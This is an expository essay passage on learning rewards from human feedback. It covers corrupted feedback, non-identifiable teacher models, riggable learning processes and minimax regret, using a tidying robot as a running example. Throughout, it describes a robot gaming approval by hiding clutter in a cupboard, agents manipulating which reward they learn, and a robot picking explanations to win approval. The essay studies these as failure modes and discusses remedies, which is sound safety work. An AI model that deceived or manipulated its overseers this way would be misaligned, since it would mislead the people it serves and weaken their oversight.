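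The earlier choice between two buttons illustrated their no-free-lunch theorem. If the robot can rule out no reward function and no form of corruption, every policy $\pi$ has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\max_{\pi'}\text{Reg}(\pi').$$

Reversing the rewards shows why. Suppose that over ten steps the best policy earns 10, the worst earns 0, and the robot earns 7. Now replace each true reward $r$ with $1-r$, and change the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The robot acts the same way but now earns 3, while the formerly worst policy earns 10. The robot falls short of the best policy by 3 in the first case and 7 in the second. Whatever the robot does, the two shortfalls add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more.

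The designers may also be sure that some states are safe, such as a laboratory where they have checked the sensors, and that at most $q$ of the other states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that this knowledge is not enough if the robot can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, because nothing then contradicts an inflated reward. Even a robot that treats observed rewards purely as evidence about true ones can do almost as badly as possible, losing 0.99 per step out of a possible 1 in some environments with 100 states.

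Learning becomes possible again if the robot gets feedback about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one gives corrupt feedback. If it observes only the reward of the state it is in, and sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0 (if the second state is corrupt), or both 1 (if the first is). Now suppose that in each state it receives a report on both, and both reports give 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If either value were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so the reports must be right.

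Everitt and colleagues prove that a robot maximising expected true reward has average regret that approaches zero if it can observe every state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. If at most two states are corrupt ($q = 2$), reports from five states are enough, because at least three are true. The theorem also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, that it considers a countable set of possible environments, and that an uncorrupted state gives either a true report or none.

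A supervisor who evaluates situations while the robot is back in the laboratory can meet these conditions. So can stories, since people can tell a story about any situation almost anywhere. Demonstrations are less suitable because they mainly provide information about states near the person. In one of the paper's examples, a robot and a person move between two places, A and B. In B, the robot always sees her choose the action for staying, but half the time they end up in A anyway. She may want to stay, and the action may work only half the time. Or she may be choosing the action for leaving, which also works half the time, and the robot's sensors may misread it in B. Nothing that happens in A can show which explanation is right.

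The theorem covers errors that depend on the robot's location. A teacher who falsely believes that her things are in their place will believe it in every room, so asking her in five rooms would yield the same wrong report five times, and a majority vote would confirm it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational or mistaken teachers probably need different assumptions. They also note that, without any assumptions, a learner cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. The reversed teacher causes this kind of corruption, and calling a state safe assumes that she is not there.

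### Decisions made before the answer is known

A teacher's choices sometimes reveal more about her preferences when she knows less about the situation. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If the tests are perfectly clear, any sensible doctor treats only the patients who are having a heart attack, regardless of how bad she thinks it is to miss one. If the tests are unclear, her view of how bad it is to miss one affects whom she treats.

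Let $q$ be the probability that a patient is having a heart attack, $c$ the loss from treating someone who isn't, and $1-c$ the loss from failing to treat someone who is. Treatment has an expected loss of $(1-q)c$, and doing nothing has an expected loss of $q(1-c)$, so the doctor should treat the patient when $q\ge c$. If she starts to treat at a probability of 10 per cent, $c$ is 0.1, which means she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

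To estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough for the learner to see

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the learner needs 738. If every case is clear, $p_c$ is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

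A teacher's choices under uncertainty can reveal how strong her preferences are, even if she never makes a mistake. The perfect teacher in the earlier example ranked winning the gamble above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize was 11 or 9. But if she had to accept or refuse the gamble before she knew the outcome, she would accept it for 11 and refuse it for 9.

These results assume that the doctor and the learner both know the true probability for each patient, that the doctor minimises expected cost, and that she prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones. The last assumption puts $c$ between 0 and 1 and excludes a reversed doctor. The assumption about known probabilities is probably the hardest to meet. A doctor with a $c$ of 0.2 who overestimates every risk by a factor of two starts to treat at a true probability of 10 per cent, as does an accurate doctor with a $c$ of 0.1.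 The two make the same decisions, so the learner needs a model of the doctor's beliefs to tell them apart, as it does in the work of Lang and colleagues.

The doctor might use only some of the available information, such as blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows what she uses, essentially the same formula applies. If the learner has to work this out, the number of decisions it needs to observe can grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. This case also requires a technical condition on how her possible decision rules differ, and Laidlaw and Russell give an example where $c$ is not identifiable without it. $c$ is also not identifiable if the learner knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible ones. The paper contains proofs but no experiments with people, and Laidlaw and Russell concede that real people may not follow expected-utility theory.

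### When informative situations are rare

A learner that only watches may have to wait a long time for a case near the threshold. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) estimates how much more feedback is needed when only a small share of situations is informative. It is a working paper, and it proposes simulations but reports no results from them.

The learner has to choose between two reward functions that differ only in a small region, which contains a share $\alpha$ of all situations. The teacher's answers there are biased, with probabilities that differ from one half by $\varepsilon$. Outside the region, her answers are coin tosses. If choosing the wrong reward function costs $\gamma$, then after $n$ situations the learner's expected loss in the worse of the two cases is at least

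$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)},\qquad \kappa(\varepsilon)=4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon)\approx 8\varepsilon^2.$$

The number of situations needed therefore grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$. If the region contains 1 per cent of situations and the answers there split 60 to 40, the learner needs at least about 4,000 situations to reduce the expected loss to a hundredth of $\gamma$. If the answers split 55 to 45, it needs at least 16,000.

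If the learner can recognise the region, it can ask questions only there and follow the majority of the answers. Gaikwad's second bound implies that about 230 answers with a 60 to 40 split are enough to reach the same target. This saves the teacher a great deal of work, but the learner still has to look through about 23,000 situations to find 230 in the region, because only one in a hundred belongs to it. A learner that can create the situations itself, as the robot does when it opens the cupboard, also avoids the search.

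Gaikwad suggests looking for the region by auditing a sample of the answers, or by finding situations where two separately trained reward models disagree. If a detector detects only half of the situations in the region, the learner has to look through twice as many situations.

However, the paper's description of the bias undermines the second bound. The answers favour the better action 60 per cent of the time in one world and only 40 per cent in the other. If there are two actions, and the better one in the first world is the worse one in the second, the answers favour the same action 60 per cent of the time in both worlds. This is the reversed teacher again, confined to a small region, and no number of questions would show which world the learner is in. The second bound needs answers that differ between the worlds, for instance because they always lean towards the better action. With that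 correction, the calculation shows how many answers a learner needs when they lean only slightly towards the better action.

### Teaching people to answer by a formula

Developers can also try to make the teacher fit the formula that the learner assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), tested whether people can learn to judge by summed reward or by regret. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game, including how many points each event was worth, and then compared pairs of routes of equal length. The researchers tried to steer one group towards summed reward and another towards regret, and checked whether each group's answers fitted the intended formula better than a control group's did:

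| Method | People per group | Moved towards summed reward? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each route's summed reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach them in one game and test them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because it requires the true reward function, which the learner is supposed to infer. Changing the question would be much easier. The researchers asked one group which path had better immediate outcomes and another which path reflected better decision-making, instead of asking which path they preferred. In a further experiment, with ten people per group and a game that included chance, neither of the new questions moved people significantly towards its intended formula. A question meant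 to make them consider the expected outcome moved them towards regret instead.

Teaching people about regret may have failed to carry over to the second game because the calculation was tiring. Participants who learned about regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those who learned to add up rewards. The control group's answers were also already fairly close to the regret formula, so there was less room for improvement.

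In most of the experiments, steering people towards a formula also helped a learner that used it to find a good policy. One exception was the group that learned to calculate summed reward and then compared routes in the same game. Their answers fitted the formula well, but the learned rewards still led to comparatively poor behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of summed reward, since the answers did not determine the reward even after training had settled how to interpret them.

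One suggestion is to ask people about both summed reward and regret, then combine the answers. Answers about summed reward show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and answers about regret show whether buying the ticket was a mistake.

Some of the studies are small, with only nine or ten people per group. The points in the game also stood in for people's own wishes, so the results show that people can apply a formula to rewards they have just learned. Checking whether they would apply it to their own wishes is harder, because a researcher would have to know those wishes to compare them with the answers. This kind of training also does not correct false beliefs. A teacher who had learned to judge the quality of decisions would still approve of the robot hiding the clutter if she thought it had stored the clutter.

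### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose which teacher to ask, without changing the teachers themselves. The teachers share one utility function but differ in reliability $\beta$ and query cost. At each step, the learner either acts on what it knows or asks a teacher to compare two items.

The most reliable teacher is not always the most useful, because a teacher who rarely errs does not reveal how much better one item is than another. In the paper's main example, a system recommends conferences to a doctoral student and can ask professors which kinds of paper are relevant to her. Each conference offers a different mix of papers, so the best choice depends on how much more relevant one kind is than another.

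In simulations of this task, a learner that planned when and whom to ask earned more and estimated the utilities more accurately than learners that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. A learner that could choose when to ask but not whom typically failed to identify the best conference. The simulated professors followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so these tests give little evidence of how well the method would work with real professors.

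The learner can also estimate how reliable each teacher is. If it knows which of two items is better, and a teacher chooses the worse one with probability $P$, then

$$\beta\,\left[U(\text{better})-U(\text{worse})\right]=\ln\!\left(\frac1P-1\right).$$

For example, if one teacher chooses the worse item 12 per cent of the time and another chooses it 27 per cent of the time, the right side is about 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The first teacher is therefore about twice as reliable. The learner can't determine the size of either $\beta$ without information about how much better one item is, but it can compare the teachers without that information.

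A learner that did not know which item was better could interpret the first teacher's answers in two ways. She might prefer the item she usually chooses and be fairly reliable, or she might prefer the other item and usually report the opposite of her preference. Freedman and colleagues rule out the second interpretation by assuming that $\beta$ is never negative. A single comparison whose right answer is known from a source other than her feedback would also reveal a teacher who reverses all her answers, but not one who reverses her answers only on other comparisons.

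The method also depends on the teachers wanting the same thing. If one professor has different priorities from the rest, the learner will treat her disagreement as unreliability. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of reliability could lead a system to consult some groups too rarely and exclude their perspectives.

### Feedback about interpretation

Demski proposes letting the teacher correct how the learner interprets her feedback, as well as how the learner behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the hypothesis that anything she rewards is good fits every reward she gives, including rewards the learner obtains by manipulating her. She can reject this hypothesis if she can comment on it directly.

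In the cupboard example, the robot could ask her what she means when she presses "good". She might reply that she presses it for a clear floor and cares about nothing else, or that she takes a clear floor as a sign that everything is in its place. If such replies are right nine times out of ten, her answer shifts the odds between models A and B as much as opening the cupboard does. Her answer may also help with wardrobes, drawers and computer files, because the robot can be more careful with them once it knows that her approval does not cover what she can't see. Showing her one cupboard provides direct evidence only about cupboards.

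A person's comments may be wrong too, so Demski also wants the learner to accept feedback on how it interprets comments, feedback on how it interprets that feedback, and so on, with no final level. The learner could never learn infinitely many levels separately, so it would have to apply what it learned about good and bad interpretations at one level to all the others. People may not be much help at the higher levels, since someone who can easily say what is wrong with a full cupboard might overlook the same problem when asked to approve a general rule for interpreting evidence. But the learner may not need many levels, because a roughly correct idea of what it means to be helpful could be enough.

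Further levels make no difference for the reversed teacher. Her rule $\Omega^-$ can cover comments as well as button presses, so she describes both her presses and her comments exactly as the teacher in model B does. Every comment has the same probability under both models, so even an endless series of them leaves the odds at 1,000 to 1. Armstrong's plan to learn normative assumptions from people had the same problem.

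Demski's scheme can avoid this problem because the teacher's feedback can change a hypothesis's weight directly instead of serving as evidence about it. She could tell the learner to discard the reversed model, which would set its probability to zero and break the tie. But a reversed teacher would give the same instruction, and the learner would then serve her badly, so the scheme still assumes that people mean what they say about their own feedback. The learner must also recognise when it has manipulated her into giving an instruction, which again requires interpreting her feedback.

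For most people, taking such instructions at face value seems a reasonable starting point, but it helps less with mistakes the teacher doesn't know she is making. If she has never thought about the cupboard, she won't tell the robot that her approval doesn't cover what is inside.

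## Choosing a policy when the hypotheses cannot be separated

Suppose the tidying robot can't test its teacher. She never opens the cupboard, the robot can't open it in front of her or speak to her, and she only presses "good" or "bad". Her presses have nearly ruled out model C, in which she checks the cupboard, but they fit models A and B equally well. The robot still has to choose what to do about tonight's clutter, even if it chooses to leave it on the floor.

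The robot needs to know how much is at stake under each model as well as how probable each one is. Suppose the learner gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, slightly more even than the earlier odds of 2 to 1, and uses these utilities:

| | If A is true | If B is true | Average, weighted 0.6 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the clutter | 0.7 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Hide it in the cupboard | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
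| Leave it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under A, storing is worth less than hiding because it takes longer. Under B, hiding the clutter in a cupboard is worse than leaving it where she can see it, because she would think the job was finished.

The robot should store the clutter, even though A is more probable and hiding is best under A. Hiding is 2 points worse than storing if B is true, while storing is only 0.3 points worse than hiding if A is true. Storing therefore scores higher on average as long as the prior probability of A is below about 0.87.

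### Merging the tied models

The same calculation works for any number of tied models. Let $E$ be a set of observationally equivalent models $M_1,\dots,M_k$ with prior probabilities $p_i$ and utility functions $u_i$, and let $w_i=p_i/\sum_j p_j$ be each model's share of the set. Feedback never changes the odds between these models, so after any record $D$ the probability of $M_i$ is $w_i\,p(E\mid D)$. The set therefore contributes to the expected utility of a policy $\pi$

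$$\sum_i p(M_i\mid D)\,\mathbb{E}[u_i\mid\pi]=p(E\mid D)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i u_i\;\Big|\;\pi\Big]=p(E\mid D)\,\mathbb{E}[\bar u\mid\pi].$$

Feedback can change $p(E\mid D)$ but not the weights inside $\bar u$. The learner can therefore replace the whole set with one hypothesis whose utility function is $\bar u$ without changing any policy's expected utility. In Cederborg and Oudeyer's easiest problem, where the learner knows how to interpret the feedback, it also maximises a weighted sum of utility functions, but those weights change with each new signal.

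Armstrong argues in *Probabilities, weights, sums* that if an agent will learn nothing more about which reward function is right, it makes no difference whether the agent treats the numbers 0.6 and 0.4 as probabilities or as measures of importance. This is why Alice and Bob, the two charity donors, made the same donations as long as Alice could learn nothing new.

Merging the models is valid only under three conditions. First, the models must be equivalent under every policy open to the learner, including those it hasn't tried. Suppose the robot can open the cupboard in front of the teacher after all, and her press then identifies the right model nine times in ten. If the robot hides the clutter after a "good" and stores it after a "bad", its expected utility for the next evening rises from 0.82 to about 0.90. A robot that had already merged the models would see no benefit in opening the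 door, because storing has the higher $\bar u$ whatever she presses.

The models must also make the same predictions about the world. Suppose the robot can carry everything down to a basement that nobody visits. It believes that a woman who cares about her things probably lost some in a flood, so it gives the basement a 50 per cent chance of flooding under B and none under A. A dry basement is worth 1 under both models, and a flooded one is worth 1 under A and −1 under B. The basement's expected utility is 1 under A and 0 under B, which averages 0.60. If the robot averages the utilities and the chances of flooding separately, it gets 0.84 and chooses the basement over storing. This ignores the fact that the basement can flood only under B, the model in which she cares about her things. The robot should instead calculate a policy's expected utility within each model before averaging.

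Finally, the utilities must be on a common scale, which is much harder to ensure.

### Why questions about the tie are worthless

The value of a question is the expected improvement in the learner's choice once it has the answer. If $o$ stands for the possible answers, this is

$$\sum_o p(o)\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[u\mid\pi,o]-\max_\pi\mathbb{E}[u\mid\pi].$$

If every answer is as likely under A as under B, their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 whatever the teacher answers. The robot then stores the clutter and expects 0.82, as it would have without asking. The question has no value, or negative value if it annoys the teacher. Questions that help to separate the merged pair from model C can still be worth asking.

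A question can be worthless even when it changes the odds. Suppose a test is right only seven times in ten. After a result in favour of A, the probability of A is 0.78, which is below 0.87, so the robot stores the clutter whatever the result, and a single test has no value for that evening's decision. Cederborg and Oudeyer similarly point out that telling two very different utility functions apart can be useless, since both may recommend the same policy.

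Relying on this calculation is risky if the robot's list of possible actions is incomplete. A robot that is certain no test exists has no reason to look for one, so it may overlook an easy way to find out what she wants. Giving some probability to tests outside that list would give it a reason to keep looking.

### The problem of scale

Dividing all of B's utilities by ten makes storing worth 0.1, hiding −0.1 and leaving 0. Model B still ranks the options in the same order and predicts the same presses. But the average is now 0.46 for storing and 0.56 for hiding, so the robot hides the clutter, even though the teacher has given no new feedback.

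Dividing B's utilities by ten affects the choice in the same way as dividing B's weight by ten. The weights become 0.6 and 0.04, as if the learner were 94 per cent sure of A. Adding a constant to B's utilities would not change the choice, since every option would gain the same amount.

Feedback often can't determine the scale of a reward function, because larger rewards can produce the same feedback as a more reliable person. This is harmless for a single reward function, but it can do harm when the learner adds two together, because scaling one changes its influence on the sum.

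One way to fix the scale is to set the worst option to 0 and the best to 1 in every model. In the cupboard example, hiding, leaving and storing are then worth 0, 0.5 and 1 under B, and storing beats hiding by 0.82 to 0.60. But the result depends on which options are included. Suppose the robot could also put everything out with the rubbish, which is worth 1 under A, since it clears the floor quickly, and −19 under B. After rescaling, hiding is worth 0.9 under B and beats storing by 0.96 to 0.82, so adding an option the robot would never choose has switched its choice from storing to hiding.

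A more promising way is to compare everything with an outcome that both models value equally. For example, the robot might assume that losing an evening to a power cut is equally bad for her under A and B, and measure a full cupboard in power cuts. This is easier to defend than comparing utilities between different people, which averaging over a divided pool requires, because both models describe the same woman. However, asking her whether a full cupboard is worse than a power cut would break the tie, which we have assumed the robot can't do. It therefore has to estimate the exchange rate from what it knows about people like her, and its assumption that she minds power cuts equally under both models may be wrong.

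The designer may not need an exact rate. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, storing is the better choice if wrongly hiding the clutter is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly storing it. With the original numbers, it is nearly seven times as bad. A designer could be confident that the ratio is above 1.5 without knowing whether it is four or ten, so it seems best to ask directly how the two mistakes compare.

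### Where the prior comes from

The learner also needs some way to set the weights. Armstrong has argued that a prior over human preferences is of little use by itself, because almost the whole problem is how to update it. The learner needs a joint prior over what people want and how they behave. He regards this joint prior as essentially the same as the normative assumptions that his theorem with Mindermann requires.

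Suppose we know from a survey that half of people want their things stored and half want only a clear floor. This prior over wishes does not determine the odds between A and B, which also depend on how many of those who want storage never look in the cupboard. If half of them never look, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Once the presses have ruled out C, the probability of A rises to 0.67, and the robot should store the clutter. If only one in ten never looks, B starts at 0.05, A ends at 0.91, and the robot should hide the clutter.

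Data from other people could help. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that a learner with access to many teachers could estimate how teachers vary while it works out how to interpret each one. If researchers opened the cupboard in a thousand other homes, they could use the results to estimate reasonable odds for this one, provided that this teacher resembles the others. Records from a thousand homes where the cupboard stayed shut would not separate the hypotheses, because they would fit the data equally well in every home.

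### Learners that can influence what they learn

A bad updating rule can also give the learner a reason to manipulate the evidence. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn what to maximise while they are already acting. If $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and the updating rule gives each reward function $R$ a probability after that history, the value of a policy is

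$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h).$$

An agent can raise this number by earning more reward or by producing a history for which the rule selects a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is easier, so it earns 10, while medicine earns 1. If the child knows that its parents agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*, because the right reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the history merely provides evidence about it:

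$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

If instead the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. This process is *riggable*, which means that the expected reward function depends on the policy. Suppose asking the mother now lowers the reward by 1 point under either goal. The child still asks her, because it then earns 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Yet asking her is worse than asking the father under both goals, by 9 to 10 for banker and 0 to 1 for doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way, while an agent with a riggable process always does so under some relabelling of the reward functions.

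An agent can still influence an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. White's victory is the goal half the time either way, so the expected reward function does not change. The agent makes the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

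As a remedy, the paper proposes defining the right reward function by what the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time has an incentive to write in the envelope itself. If it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by doing so.

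Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with money, a stethoscope and both parents. The default policy was to go straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct:

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its reward by the mother's answer | Reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
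| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The remedy requires designers to work out a lot in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want to be able to correct mistakes later may therefore have to give up some protection against manipulation.

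An averaged utility with weights from a fixed prior is uninfluenceable, because nothing the robot does can change the weights. This would no longer be true if the designer told the robot to adopt whatever wish the teacher expressed when asked. With B's utilities divided by ten, the robot could get a utility of 1 if she said she wanted only a clear floor, but at most 0.1 if she said she wanted her things stored, so it would have a reason to ask a leading question. On the original scale it would have no such reason, because the best option is worth 1 under either model.

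### Planning for the worst case

A learner could also try to do without a prior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the *feasible set*, which contains all those that fit the feedback, and act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest loss in the worst case:

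$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;L(r,x).$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the feasible set and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. When $x$ is a policy for the robot to follow, the loss is the policy's regret, so the rule is *minimax regret*.

In the cupboard example, storing has a regret of 0.3 under A and 0 under B, hiding has 0 and 2, and leaving has 1 under both. Storing therefore has the smallest maximum regret, whatever the probabilities of A and B. If the robot can randomise, it does slightly better by hiding the clutter 13 per cent of the time and storing it otherwise, which limits its expected regret to 0.26 under either hypothesis. Lazzati and Metelli call this limit the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the task. It measures how much harm an ambiguity can do, whereas the test of Skalse and colleagues shows only whether it can do any. If the limit is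 too high, the designer can collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

The same idea applies to estimating how much better one policy is than another, and there is an algorithm for this task. Storing is worse than hiding by 0.3 if A is true and better by 2 if B is true. The most robust estimate of storing's advantage is the midpoint, 0.85, which can be wrong by as much as 1.15.

Minimax regret also requires a common scale. If we divide B's utilities by ten, hiding the clutter has a maximum regret of 0.2 and storing it still has a maximum regret of 0.3, so the robot hides it. If the robot can randomise, it hides the clutter 60 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent. Lazzati and Metelli require the reward for each step to lie between 0 and 1, but this does not ensure a common scale, because a reward function that uses only a tenth of that range also meets the requirement.

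The main drawback of ignoring probabilities is that an absurd hypothesis counts as much as a sensible one. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the learner knows how to interpret the feedback, which keeps many absurd hypotheses out of the feasible set. Without that assumption, the set also includes the reversed teacher, who presses "good" for what she dislikes. For her, storing is worth −1 and hiding is worth 1. Storing and hiding then both have a maximum regret of 2, while leaving the clutter has a maximum regret of 1. A robot that follows the rule without randomising therefore leaves everything on the floor, which isn't the best option under any of the three models. If the robot maximised the averaged utility instead, a reversed teacher a thousand times less likely than the teacher in B would make almost no difference. Minimax regret is most attractive when the designer trusts the list of hypotheses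 and the scale but doesn't know how likely each hypothesis is.

### Letting the teacher act

The robot could also leave the clutter to the teacher, who would push it into the cupboard under A and put everything away properly under B. Seeing what she did would let the robot distinguish the two models, but she gets the outcome she wants even if the robot doesn't see it. That outcome has a value of 1 under either model, compared with an average of 0.82 if the robot stores the clutter, so leaving the job to her is better if her effort reduces that value by less than 0.18 on average.

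The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy has developed a theory of delegative learning, in which an agent can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. In a simple case, one of three actions leads to a permanent trap, another does nothing, and the third earns a reward, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It delegates for a while, learns which action the advisor takes most often, and repeats that action from then on. It avoids the trap and eventually does better than the advisor, who still wastes some turns doing nothing.

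Kosoy proves that, under certain conditions on the advisor, such an agent obtains nearly all the achievable value as its planning horizon grows. The advisor may make mistakes, but serious ones must become less likely as the stakes rise. The advisor must also know the environment and the reward. If the advisor has only beliefs about the environment, the agent does as well as possible according to those beliefs.

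These conditions are normative assumptions about how the advisor's actions relate to what is good for her. The reversed teacher acts against her own wishes and also reports them backwards. If the robot hands the job over to her, the result is wrong, but no worse than she would have achieved without a robot.

Delegation is most useful for rare decisions where a mistake would be permanent. It is a poor solution for everyday tidying, since the teacher presumably got the robot so she wouldn't have to tidy. It also doesn't help with tasks she can't do.

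### Doing what the teacher would approve

Some hypotheses fit the feedback equally well but attribute different beliefs and utilities to the teacher. In *Policy Alignment*, Demski gives the example of an agent that appears to ignore all evidence that love isn't real. The agent may think a world without real love is extremely improbable, or it may not care what happens in such a world. Both explanations predict the same choices. More generally, a change in an agent's probabilities can offset a change in its utilities and leave every decision the same, a result Demski credits to Jeffrey and Bolker.

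He proposes that the robot should do what the teacher would want it to do by her own beliefs. If $P_H$ and $U_H$ are her probabilities and utilities, and $e$ is what the robot knows, it should choose

$$\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_{P_H}\!\left[U_H\mid\text{the robot does } a \text{ when it knows } e\right].$$

Demski first called this policy approval and later renamed it policy alignment. The robot does not have to separate the human's probabilities from her utilities, because any combination that explains all her choices gives the same answer.

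For example, the two teachers who judged the cliff road both preferred the inland road, one because she overestimated the risk of a crash and the other because she minded a crash far more. Under policy alignment, the car takes the inland road for either teacher. A car that used the true risk and considered the two teachers equally likely would take the cliff road, worth 6.7 on average, compared with 6 for the inland road.

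One objection is that the robot may know better than the teacher. A commenter on the post imagines an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how it knows them, and says it should surely buy the ticket even if its owner would object. Demski replies that this depends on whether the owner thinks the AI is usually right about lottery tickets. If she does, she would approve of a policy of buying tickets when the AI is confident, and if she doesn't, she has good reason not to want it to act on that confidence.

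She judges what the robot should do given what it knows, so its knowledge can still affect what it does. Steve, who ordered his robot towards the burglar, would probably approve in advance a policy of staying hidden whenever the camera showed someone much too tall to be Bill. But if Steve would reject a plan even after considering what the robot might know, the robot should not carry it out, however good it thinks the plan is. Demski sees this restraint as an advantage, particularly when there is no time to find out who is right.

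The main drawback is that the teacher's mistakes can limit what the robot does for her. Demski accepts two other problems. Human beliefs are probably incoherent, so the learner would still have to decide which ones to treat as errors, and a robot's policy may be too complicated for anyone to judge. Explaining the policy to the teacher could help, but it would also change her beliefs, and a robot that needs her approval might choose its explanations to get that approval.

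Policy alignment does not resolve the uncertainty between models A and B. Under A the teacher would approve of a policy of hiding the clutter, but under B she would reject it as soon as she understood it. The robot could avoid the problem of scale by following the policy she would most probably choose. Because A has a probability of 0.6, the robot would then hide the clutter, no matter how much she would mind under B.
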